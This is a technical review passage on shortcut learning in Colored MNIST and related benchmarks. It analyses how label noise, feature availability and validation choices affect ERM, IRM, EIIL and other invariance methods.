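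Each example in the dataset has 300 inputs. One equals the label, one is a shortcut with the value +10 or −10, and the other 298 are random noise. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. After 50,000 epochs on 1,000 training examples, a logistic regression model classified all of them correctly but less than 40% of the test examples. It got about 90% right where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

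A rough sum of squared weights shows how this can happen. The stable input has a size of 1, so a classifier that uses it alone needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. The examples the shortcut gets wrong then have a margin of −1. The model can raise each of them to 1 by memorizing the example's noise, which adds about 4/300 to the sum. With five such examples, the total including the shortcut is about 0.08, far less than the 1 that the stable input requires.

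This is the same kind of trade-off that Qiao and Low analyzed for noisy labels, but with no mislabeled examples. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough shortcut outweighs the stable feature if the noise has enough dimensions and fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut. Their proof also covers models with fewer weights than training examples.

The experiment is a borderline case. About 100 of its 1,000 examples contradict the shortcut, and the rough count for that many gives a total of 1.34, more than the stable input needs. Slow convergence like that described by Nagarajan and colleagues may therefore explain part of the poor test result.

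Puli and colleagues also tried changing the preference by designing or adapting four loss functions that discourage margins above a certain size. A classifier that uses only the stable feature can give every example the same margin, but one that relies on the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples that fit the shortcut. On Waterbirds, these losses reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% to 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM.

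ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with two ordinary settings, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both keep margins from growing too large.

Equal margins can't be used to identify shape in the original Colored MNIST. A quarter of the images are mislabeled, and any rule based on shape gives those images negative margins, so it can't make all the margins equal and positive.

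### Predictivity and availability

Skews, simplicity and margins all concern how easily training picks up a feature, rather than how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease "availability" and vary it separately from predictivity in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

Each example in the artificial data contains two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature predicts the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut does so at most as often. Multiplying the shortcut by a constant makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The experiment measures how closely a model's decisions follow the shortcut, then subtracts the figure for the best possible classifier, because even that classifier makes some use of the shortcut when the core feature is imperfect.

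With enough amplification, networks relied too heavily on the less predictive feature, for example when the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result for logistic regression. The results probably differ because the inputs in this experiment vary only along two directions, one for each feature, and contain no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorize exceptions.

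The same effect appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features, and made the circle larger. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied more on the circle's color than the square's, even when the circle's color was less predictive.

They also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer. With ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. For a core feature that is 90% predictive and a shortcut that is 85% predictive, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. But this indicates little about the size of the bias, because the two features differ only from the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure onward, and in a linear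 network they don't differ at all.

In Waterbirds, a more realistic case, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background agreed with the label. As agreement increased, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than it would for the best classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or took away the background's color. These changes made the background less available without changing the labels.

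Availability and predictivity are not fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability increased with the correlation between the shortcut and the label. On Waterbirds, the measure also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than the bird. The high proportion of landbirds in that dataset acts as another shortcut, which complicates the comparison.

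### Whether the two tests share a target

Colored MNIST penalizes a model for using color whether its labels are clean or noisy, so the two versions arguably measure the same thing. Anyone who already knows that color is the problem can remove it and train a model that does well on both.

Clean-label tests differ from the original benchmark when a method has to learn from the data that it should ignore color. In clean data, shape still predicts the label in the examples where color does not, so a larger dataset, longer training or a different loss may be enough. In the original benchmark's pooled data, color is the better predictor and nothing marks it as spurious, so a method needs further information, such as the division into environments.

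The two-color experiments in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* support this distinction, since more data greatly improved ERM's test accuracy with clean labels but barely helped with noisy ones.

Clean scores can also vary widely with the training procedure. ERM scored 60.3% on the clean ten-color version of Ahuja and colleagues, but only 11.2% on a test of the same name in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021). That second ERM model scored 95.4% on held-out training data. If both papers used the same recipe, about 95.5% of those images have their digit's color, so color alone would give almost exactly the same score. The second model apparently learned only color, even though shape would have allowed almost perfect accuracy in both tests.

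### Swapping color and shape

Color is also easy to learn in the original benchmark, so label noise might not be the only reason that ERM follows color. Swapping the roles of color and shape could help separate these explanations. A model should have trouble ignoring color but not shape if ease of learning matters most, but should follow the better predictor in both cases if predictivity matters most.

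Nam and colleagues made this swap with clean labels. They trained networks to recognize either the digit or the color, with the other as the spurious feature. They did the same with Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object usually comes with its own kind of image distortion, such as fog or pixelation. The two features agreed in 99% of the training images and were unrelated in the test images.

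| Feature to recognize | Spurious feature | Accuracy after biased training (%) | Accuracy after unbiased training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Color | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Color | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| Object | Distortion | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Distortion | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, but it does serious harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn. The result on clean data therefore depends mainly on how easy each feature is to learn.

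With the original noise rates, ERM should fail whether color or shape is the spurious feature. In the swapped version, color would determine the preliminary label, a quarter of the labels would be flipped, and the digit's shape would then be chosen to match the final label, with the usual error rates. A network that correctly sorted 96% of digits into 0–4 or 5–9 could predict about 82% of the training labels from shape, compared with 75% from color. ERM should therefore learn to follow shape, despite its lower availability, and score about 13% on the test set. If it scored 75% because it followed color instead, availability would have outweighed predictivity.

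The swapped experiment by Kamath and colleagues doesn't settle this, because at its noise rate of 0.1 the invariant feature is still the better predictor.

Another check is to subtract the best classifier's reliance on color from the trained network's, following Hermann and colleagues. At η = 0.25, the best classifier for the training data follows color on every image and scores 10% on the test set. ERM usually scores slightly higher, so it shows no excess reliance on color for availability to explain. Availability could still affect how quickly a network learns color, but the final score doesn't measure that.

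In Qiao and Low's experiments, ERM falls ten points short at η = 0.10, where the best classifier predicts from shape. Availability could help explain this shortfall, so a noise rate just below the threshold is better suited to detecting an availability effect than the benchmark's usual 0.25.

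## How scores and method rankings depend on the noise rate

Some methods that do well on Colored MNIST at its usual label noise rate fail at lower rates, where ERM does well. Creager and colleagues found the clearest example in 2021 with their own method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL).

### Inferring environments from a trained model

IRM needs training data that someone has already divided into environments. EIIL starts from pooled data and creates the division itself:

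1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's IRMv1 penalty becomes as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM, or with another method that uses environments.

The second step is IRM in reverse, since IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only color, the best division puts every image whose color agrees with its label in one environment and all other images in the second. Color then predicts the label correctly for every image in the first environment and none in the second, a much larger difference than the original 80% and 90%. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments because the label flips are independent of the color flips. The IRM objective therefore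 strongly discourages using color but not shape.

The table gives their results at the usual noise rate of 0.25, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3 | 13.8 |
| IRM with the original environments | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| EIIL with an ERM reference model | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| EIIL with a hand-coded color model as reference | 75.9 | 68.0 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 75.3 | 72.6 |

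EIIL beat IRM by 2.9 points without using the original environments, although both scores had standard deviations of more than two points. This may be because the environments EIIL infers differ more in how color relates to the label than the original ones do. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) trained IRM on two environments with color flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9. IRM scored about 73%, as high as their network trained on gray images.

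EIIL also worked on Waterbirds, where the labels are clean. It raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points. GroupDRO with the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. EIIL's reference model was trained for only one epoch. A fully trained ERM model classifies every Waterbirds training image correctly, so it leaves no errors to use in identifying birds with unusual backgrounds.

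### What happens with less label noise

Creager and colleagues varied the label noise rate η on Colored MNIST. Above η = 0.2, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 0.1 and 0.2, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 0.1, EIIL failed, while ERM did well.

The reference model causes this reversal. At low noise rates ERM relies mostly on shape, so the images it gets wrong are mainly the mislabeled ones. If EIIL puts these errors in one environment and the remaining images in a second, shape is always wrong in the first and always right in the second, so it looks spurious. Color agrees with the final label on 85% of the images in both environments, because the color flips are independent of the label flips. Color therefore looks invariant, and the IRM objective favors keeping it and dropping shape.

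The experiment with the hand-coded color model supports this explanation. With that model as its reference, EIIL did well at every noise rate in the sweep, so low noise itself did not prevent the final IRM step from learning shape. But hand-coding the reference model requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious.

The limits of 0.1 and 0.2 match the color flip rates of the two original training environments. But ERM trains on pooled data, so its behavior should change at η = 0.15.

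The middle range is probably broad because shape and color are almost equally predictive near the threshold. When the two disagree, shape is right in 56% of cases at η = 0.12 and 45% at η = 0.18. A real network sometimes misclassifies digits and memorizes images, so it may well rely on both features on either side of the threshold. Its errors then include both mislabeled images and images with misleading colors, and neither feature looks fully invariant in the resulting environments.

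### Varying the color flip rate instead

In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied the same threshold by varying the color flip rate instead of the label noise rate. They kept label noise at 0.2 and made five training sets with overall color flip rates from 0.1 to 0.3.

At a color flip rate of 0.1, color predicts the label with 90% accuracy and shape with 80%. Raising the flip rate to 0.3 lowers color's accuracy to 70%, which makes shape the stronger feature. The labels in this inverse Colored MNIST are still noisy, but the best classifier for its pooled training data follows shape and would score 80% even on a test with reversed colors.

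ERM's accuracy on reversed colors improved as the color flip rate rose, while EIIL began to fail. The label noise rate stayed fixed in this sweep, so EIIL's failure doesn't require nearly clean labels. It fails when shape predicts the label well enough, relative to color, for ERM to rely on shape.

EDNIL, the method Huang and colleagues propose, stayed close to IRM throughout. It infers environments with a network that has several output heads. Each training example goes to the head that predicts its label best, so one head can learn to predict 1 for red images and another to predict 0. EDNIL trains this network alongside an invariant model and favors divisions in which the invariant model has a similar loss in every environment. This helps prevent EIIL's mistake of separating mislabeled images from the rest, because such a division would give a model that had learned shape a high loss in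 one environment and a low loss in the other.

The next table gives their main results, for a label noise rate of 0.2 and a training color flip rate of 0.15. IRM was trained here on the ideal environments, which split the data by whether color agrees with the label.

| Method | Test p = 0.1 (%) | Test p = 0.5 (%) | Test p = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.4 | 55.0 | 21.7 |
| EIIL | 79.6 | 71.7 | 63.1 |
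| EDNIL | 77.7 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| IRM with ideal environments | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.2 |

A model that ignored color would score the same in all three columns, at most 80%. EDNIL loses only 2.5 points from the first column to the last, but EIIL loses 16.5, so EIIL still relies partly on color. On the test with p = 0.1, where color still helps, the ranking is almost reversed and ERM comes first.

### Mislabeled images among a model's errors

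Several other methods use a first model's errors to find examples that contradict the spurious feature. Just Train Twice (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trains an ERM model, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Learning from Failure (Nam et al.) trains two models together. It encourages the first to rely on easy features and trains the second with more weight on examples where the first has a relatively high loss.

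With clean labels, a color-based model misclassifies exactly the images with misleading colors. When some labels are flipped, an image can also count as an error because its label is wrong. How often this happens depends on what the first model has learned. The table gives the expected errors per 10,000 training images for η = 0.25 and p = 0.15, assuming no misread digits and no memorization.

| How often the model follows shape when shape and color disagree | All errors | Correct label, misleading color | Wrong label | Share of errors with a wrong label |
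|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,500 | 1,125 | 375 | 25% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 900 | 800 | 47% |
| 40% | 1,900 | 675 | 1,225 | 64% |
| Always | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 100% |

If the first model uses only color, a quarter of its errors are mislabeled, the same share as in the whole training set. Giving these errors more weight therefore makes color less predictive without changing how predictive shape is. But if the model follows shape in even a fifth of the cases where shape and color disagree, almost half of its errors are mislabeled, and giving them more weight makes shape look less reliable than it is.

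#### How much weight the errors can bear

Even a purely color-based first model causes problems if its errors receive too much weight. Suppose each error counts k times. The effective color flip rate becomes

$$p' = \frac{0.15\,k}{0.85 + 0.15\,k}$$

while the label noise rate stays at 0.25. The best classifier for the weighted data follows shape only if p′ is between 0.25 and 0.75, which means a weight between about 1.9 and 17. Below that range it follows color. Above it, the best rule is to predict the opposite of what the color indicates, because that rule is right on more than 75% of the weighted data. With clean labels there is no upper limit, since no color rule can be more accurate than shape.

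Creager and colleagues observed what appears to be this second kind of failure. With its default settings, Learning from Failure scored 15.0% in training and 90.0% in the test, exactly the scores of a model that always predicts the opposite of the label its color usually indicates. If the first model fits the images with the usual colors almost perfectly, those images get weights close to zero, and the second model trains almost entirely on images whose color contradicts the label. On these images, the reversed color rule is right nearly every time, while shape is right only 75% of the time. When Creager and colleagues trained the first model with a loss close to ordinary cross-entropy, Learning from Failure scored 96.6% in training and 30.6% in the test, which suggests extensive memorization.

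At low noise rates, a much smaller weight on errors can be harmful. At η = 0.10, a model that follows shape gets 1,000 of 10,000 images wrong, all of them mislabeled. Color agrees with the wrong label on 850 of these. Counting each error about 1.6 times is enough to make color the better predictor in the weighted data, so a second round of training could produce a model that follows color when ERM alone would have produced one that follows shape.

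#### Using clusters instead of errors

Le and colleagues looked for misleading colors in the ERM model's internal representations. They sorted the training images into eight clusters and found that 99.99% of images shared the main color of their cluster, while 85.13% shared its main label, which is about the percentage that clusters based entirely on color would produce. The images with the less common label in each cluster are therefore almost exactly the ones with misleading colors, and about a quarter of them should be mislabeled.

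Combining these images with an equal number from the majority makes color useless as a predictor but leaves shape about 75% accurate. ERM trained on this balanced set scored 65.7%, compared with 16.9% on the full data. IRM, with the minority images as one environment and the balanced set as the other, scored 68.0%. So most of the improvement comes from selecting the images, and little from the IRM penalty.

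These experiments used only the standard label noise rate. If the rate were low enough that the ERM model represented digits mainly by shape, most minority images in each cluster would be mislabeled, and the selection could fail in the same way as EIIL's.

### Comparing scores at different noise rates

The 75% ceiling on Colored MNIST applies only at η = 0.25. At any noise rate in the test labels, a model that ignores color and puts a share r of the digits into the correct half has an expected accuracy of

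$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,r$$

The best possible score is therefore 1 − η, while guessing always gives 50%. At η = 0.25, *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) reports a method that scores 74%. If the method ignores color, it must classify 98% of the digits correctly to get this score, even though 74% looks mediocre for a two-class task.

The formula also helps compare results at different noise rates. EDNIL's 75.2% at η = 0.2 corresponds to r = 92%, and EIIL's 68.4% at η = 0.25 corresponds to r = 87%. The gap in r is five points, slightly smaller than the 6.8-point gap in raw scores.

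Small differences near the ceiling are hard to interpret. A test set has 10,000 images, and redrawing the random label flips would typically change a shape-based model's score by about 0.4 points, which is equivalent to changing r by almost a full point. Methods tested on the same flipped labels share much of this variation, but methods tested on separately generated test sets do not.

Some papers also remove the noise from the test labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* flips labels in its Colored MNIST training data but not in the test data, so a model that reads every digit correctly would score 100%. A model that scores 74% would be misreading about a quarter of the digits or still relying on color.

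A score above the highest accuracy possible from shape alone can mean that a model relies on color. Learning from Failure's 90.0% on noisy test labels is above that limit, and the model would fail if colors were related to labels as they were in training. Testing at several color flip rates, as Huang and colleagues did, would reveal this failure.

### Validation data that reward color

Training a model involves choices such as the penalty weight and the number of training steps. Researchers usually make them by comparing candidates on validation data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unseen environments is incomplete without a rule for making these choices. They compare three rules:

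- Training-domain validation selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the remaining one and repeats this for each environment. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all of them.
- Oracle validation selects the model with the highest accuracy on examples from the test environment.

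The table shows the accuracy that four simple decision rules would get on each kind of validation data for the original Colored MNIST. The last column shows accuracy in the worst inferred environment, the criterion Huang and colleagues use for EDNIL, assuming the inferred environments are ideal.

| Model predicts from | Training-domain (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) | Worst inferred environment (%) |
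|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 85 | 85 | 10 | 0 |
| Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Nothing (constant output) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reversed color | 15 | 15 | 90 | 0 |

Training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out validation both favor models that rely on color. Leaving out one training environment doesn't help, because color still matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in the omitted one. As this predicts, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that with reversed colors in the test, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1% under training-domain validation, and both scored 10.0% under leave-one-domain-out validation. IRM's large lead over ERM in other papers therefore depends on choosing its settings in a way that doesn't reward reliance on color.

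Oracle validation favors models that use shape over models that use color, but it relies on information about the test environment that a method for unseen environments shouldn't have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmarking method. They limit it to 20 candidates per method and don't allow early stopping. On Colored MNIST, it would also select a model that predicts from color with the association reversed over one that recognizes digits, if a method produced both.

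The worst-environment criterion is the only one of the four that ranks shape first, and it needs no test data. But its ranking depends on the inferred environments. If these separate mislabeled images from the rest, shape scores 0% in the worse environment and color scores 85% in both, so the criterion ranks color first.

The noise rate determines whether training-domain validation selects the right model. At η = 0.10 it would, because shape would score 90% on held-out training data and color 85%. The selection rule may therefore have little effect on a ranking of methods at low noise, but it can completely change the ranking at η = 0.25.

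Even clean labels don't make validation reliable for every choice. On Waterbirds, Huang and colleagues compared EIIL with reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. Training for 500 steps gave a slightly higher validation score, 95.8% against 94.7%, but the test results differed considerably. In their main comparison, EIIL's worst-group accuracy was 68.6%, below ERM's 72.8%, whereas Creager and colleagues had found it 18 points above ERM. The earlier study had used settings chosen with validation data that contained more of the rare combinations.

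#### An average that hides the failure

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also test on each environment in turn and average the results. On Colored MNIST, this makes reliance on color less visible. The pooled color flip rate in the two training environments is 0.55 when the test environment has p = 0.1, and 0.5 when it has p = 0.2. Color is nearly useless for prediction in both training sets, so ERM should rely on shape and score up to 75%.

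Color predicts the training labels better than shape only in the third arrangement, where the test colors are reversed. An ideal ERM classifier would therefore learn shape in the first two arrangements and color in the third, scoring 75%, 75% and 10%. Its average of 53.3% would be close to chance, even though it had learned a predictive feature each time. An ideal invariant model would average 75%.

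### When higher training accuracy predicts lower test accuracy

On many datasets, models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on a changed test distribution, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Whether Colored MNIST follows this pattern depends on the noise rate.

For a model that follows shape in a share x of the cases where shape and color disagree, the accuracies are

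$$\text{training} = (1-p) + (p-\eta)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{test} = 0.10 + (0.90-\eta)\,x$$

Following shape more often always improves test accuracy here, but it improves training accuracy only if η is below p. With p = 0.15, switching from color to shape raises training accuracy by five points at η = 0.10 but lowers it by ten at η = 0.25. The relation between training and test accuracy therefore changes from positive to negative as η rises above p.

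*Accuracy on the wrong line* found such a change in trained networks. On its version of Colored MNIST, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also had higher test accuracy when the label noise rate was low, but had lower test accuracy at higher rates. The networks had all memorized their training labels, which is an essential part of the explanation according to the paper. The equations show that a reversal on Colored MNIST can occur without memorization, although memorization may have strengthened this one.

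The paper's experiments on satellite images provide better evidence that memorization matters. The task is to recognize 30 kinds of object, with geographic region as the spurious feature and a label noise rate of 0.5. The comparison covers more than 400 networks. Among those that fitted every noisy training label, networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower test accuracy. The relation was positive among networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker among networks trained on noisy labels without memorizing them all, for instance because training stopped early.

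As in Qiao and Low's analysis, the model memorizes wrong labels by putting weight on nuisance features, so a change in those features at test time can cause errors. In the simulation in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, a larger training set improved accuracy on the training distribution but reduced test accuracy when labels were noisy. In Qiao and Low's simulation, however, more data helped.

The results probably differ because the two tests change different things. Qiao and Low measured errors on examples whose spurious feature contradicted the label, with the nuisance features unchanged. In the other simulation, the nuisance features shift in a direction that works against the model's weights. A larger dataset contains more mislabeled examples, so the model spreads weight over more nuisance features and becomes more vulnerable to the shift.

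#### Using the correlation to judge a benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, use this relation to judge benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a change in distribution reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had it, so they conclude that these datasets are misspecified, or unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and the researchers advise against averaging results across datasets.

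By this criterion, Colored MNIST is a suitable test at η = 0.25 but not at η = 0.10, even if the test colors are equally misleading. A model that follows color would still score 10% at the lower noise rate, so the test detects reliance on color, but a method can avoid that reliance without giving up training accuracy. The criterion therefore seems too strict for clean-label benchmarks, but it is appropriate for deciding whether a benchmark can show an advantage of invariant training over better ordinary training.

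A positive relation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy do worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set, and report that the examples within each group are similar in meaning.

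Label noise also complicates this kind of search. A model that reads digits better matches the recorded label less often on mislabeled test images, so a search for examples on which better models score worse would select those images even if no spurious feature were involved. The selected examples' similarity in meaning is some evidence against this explanation, since random label errors would be scattered across all kinds of examples, but systematic errors could also affect similar examples. Checking the selected examples' labels by hand would help distinguish label errors from spurious features.

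## Whether injected noise resembles real data

The paper that introduced Colored MNIST also argues that most real labels are unlike the ones in that dataset. Arjovsky and colleagues end the paper with an invented conversation between two students, Eric and Irma. Eric points out that in most supervised learning the label is a person's judgment of the input, and that dataset builders often ask several people to label the same image so that the answer is close to deterministic. If people judge images the same way everywhere, the probability of each label given the full image is the same in every environment. Irma concludes that ERM then has a great chance of succeeding.

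Ahuja and colleagues similarly write that most human-labeled datasets have fully informative invariant features, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For example, the color of a digit doesn't affect what an annotator calls it. They allow a rare exception when the object in a picture is blurred, because annotators may then go by the background.

Irma's counterexample is a model that predicts a patient's biopsy result from an X-ray. The label there is a fact about the tumor rather than someone's reading of the X-ray. Even MNIST labels can be described in both ways. Irma cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels, while Eric thinks of the label as a reader's judgment. On Schölkopf's view, a sloppy 4 that looks like a 9 is still correctly labeled 4.

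Qiao and Low generalize this into a defense of injected noise. If the input lacks some critical information, no rule can predict every label, and they treat the remaining errors as a kind of label noise. They concede that the analogy doesn't cover every case.

### What the flips could stand for

In Colored MNIST, flipping 25% of the labels is equivalent to making the digit an unreliable sign of a correct label, as an X-ray is of a biopsy result. High and low digits are about equally common, so the same data would result from choosing the final label first, picking a digit from the wrong half 25% of the time, and then choosing the color to match the label with the usual error rates.

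Real data would also need a feature that plays the role of color. Suppose a hospital sends patients to a newer scanner if blood tests suggest cancer. The scanner type, which is recognizable from the image, then carries information about the tumor that the visible anatomy doesn't. If another hospital follows this practice less strictly, scanner type predicts cancer less reliably there, just as color's reliability differs between environments in Colored MNIST. Missing information can therefore reproduce the structure of Colored MNIST even when every label is correct.

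Random annotation error can't make a photograph's background a better predictor of the label than the object itself. If an annotator occasionally presses the wrong key, the background stays the same, so it doesn't indicate that the label is wrong. Coloring the digits before flipping the labels would have the same effect in Colored MNIST, and shape would remain the better predictor.

Colored MNIST bases each digit's color on its recorded label, whether that label is right or wrong. This also has plausible counterparts in real data. A shop might file a product under the wrong category and then photograph it against that category's usual backdrop, so that the backdrop would match the wrong label.

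Blurred pictures are a less obvious case. If annotators consult the background when they can't make out the object, the background helps predict their labels. But if they all do so in the same way, the probability of each label given the whole picture is the same in every environment. The full input then satisfies IRM's invariance condition, so IRM does not penalize a model for using the background. This is a problem only if the model is meant to recognize the object rather than reproduce the annotators' labels.

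| Why the invariant feature and the label disagree | Does the spurious feature add information about the label? | Does that information vary between environments? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators make random errors | No | – |
| The input lacks information, and the spurious feature follows the true outcome | Yes | Yes, if its reliability varies |
| The recorded label, right or wrong, leaves a trace in the input | Yes | Yes, if the trace's reliability varies |
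| Annotators use the background when the object is unclear | Yes | No, if they all use it alike |

The second and third rows both match Colored MNIST but call for different test labels. If the flips stand for missing information, the test labels should include them too, as they do in the original, because the information will still be missing when someone uses the model. If the flips stand for recording errors, correct test labels make more sense.

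A noise rate of 25% is plausible. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of real-world data have corrupted labels. They also show examples from PACS, a common benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, that are mislabeled or that people can't identify. But these percentages don't measure whether a spurious feature helps to predict the errors. Researchers could check this directly for annotation errors in a dataset with several annotations per example, by testing whether the background predicts which annotations differ from the majority.

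### Random flips on real images and comments

Qiao and Low added 10% and 25% label noise to natural datasets and compared the same five methods as on Colored MNIST. The datasets included Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions Black people. The image models were ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

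They divided each of these datasets in two ways. The first made each of the four groups, such as waterbirds on land, its own environment. The second, marked with a plus sign below, used two environments with equal shares of the common groups, but one had twice as many of the rare examples as the other. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM, η = 0 (%) | IRM, η = 0 (%) | ERM, η = 0.10 (%) | IRM, η = 0.10 (%) | ERM, η = 0.25 (%) | IRM, η = 0.25 (%) |
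|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 87.0 | 61.4 | 58.8 | 48.8 | 48.3 |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 47.8 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 55.0 | 53.0 |
| CivilComments | 89.8 | 89.2 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 54.2 |
| CivilComments+ | 69.2 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 50.3 |

With noise, IRM scores below ERM in every row, whereas on Colored MNIST it scored more than 30 points higher at η = 0.25. The paper gives two figures for IRM on CelebA with four environments at η = 0.10, 59.3% and 61.7%, both below ERM's 63.1%. V-REx, the other invariance method, scored 4.5 points above ERM on CelebA+ at η = 0.10 but five points below it at η = 0.25.

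The last two columns are weak evidence because all their scores are close to chance. On Waterbirds, ERM's average accuracy fell from 91.9% with clean labels to 50.3% at η = 0.25. Even if the test labels had been just as noisy, a model as accurate as the one trained on clean labels would have scored about 71%. It isn't clear why these networks learned so little.

The same noise did much less damage on four datasets whose test images come from a new source, such as a different style of picture or another camera location. On PACS, which has seven classes, ERM scored 82.0% at η = 0.10 and 74.5% at η = 0.25. IRM scored 80.4% and 71.0%, and most of its gap with ERM at η = 0.25 came from the sketches. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, IRM trailed ERM by 0.4 and 1.6 points at the same two noise rates. Qiao and Low found that Mixup, which trains on blended images, did best overall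 on these datasets, with ERM close behind.

#### Why IRM's advantage disappeared

Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining and data augmentation leave less opportunity for memorization, because a pretrained network needs fewer training steps. On Waterbirds+ at η = 0.25, ERM reproduced 35.1% of the wrong training labels, compared with 74.5% on Colored MNIST. IRM reproduced 38.7% on Waterbirds+, slightly more than ERM, whereas on Colored MNIST it had reproduced far fewer than ERM. IRM therefore showed no resistance to noise on Waterbirds+, so the result can't show whether such resistance would have improved accuracy.

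They also suggest that real spurious features may not be easier to learn than the invariant ones. In CelebA, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair, whereas in Colored MNIST color is much easier than shape. If the spurious feature isn't easier to learn, the condition in their theorem that makes noise favor it might not hold.

Finally, the environments may be too similar. Qiao and Low say the strength of the spurious correlation differs between environments by less than two percentage points, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. Their group sizes, however, imply about three points for Waterbirds+ and half a point for CelebA+. The odds that the spurious feature misleads change by a similar factor in Waterbirds+ (2) and Colored MNIST (2.25). But the IRMv1 penalty depends on differences in percentage points, and it would be about 3.5 times smaller for a model that used only the background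 in Waterbirds+ than for one that used only color in Colored MNIST.

How they added the noise may matter more than any of this. They flipped labels in existing datasets, so a waterbird with the new label "landbird" kept its old background. This corresponds to random annotation error, the first row of the table of mechanisms. To the extent that the bird determines the original label, the background doesn't help predict the flips, and IRM should be no more likely to discard it than with clean labels.

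Balanced sampling also helped ERM in the four-environment versions. The implementation draws the same number of examples from each environment, so when each environment is one group, half of the waterbirds in the training batches are on land and the background no longer predicts the label.

These results are therefore good evidence that IRM offers pretrained networks little protection against random labeling errors, but only weak evidence about data in which the spurious feature helps predict what the invariant feature can't.

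### Gender and profession in biographies

Grunenwald and colleagues got a much more favorable result for IRM on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies annotated with profession and gender. They paired a majority-male profession with a majority-female one and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier didn't receive gender as a separate input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

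The training biographies were selected so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, gender never matched the majority, so every nurse was a man and every physician was a woman. A quarter of the training labels were flipped, and the models were scored on the original labels.

| Professions | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
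| Attorney or paralegal | 8.4 | 47.1 |
| Physician or nurse | 35.0 | 83.6 |
| DJ or nurse | 47.1 | 91.7 |
| DJ or paralegal | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Average of five similar pairs | 28.3 | 72.3 |
| Average of five dissimilar pairs | 58.4 | 85.3 |
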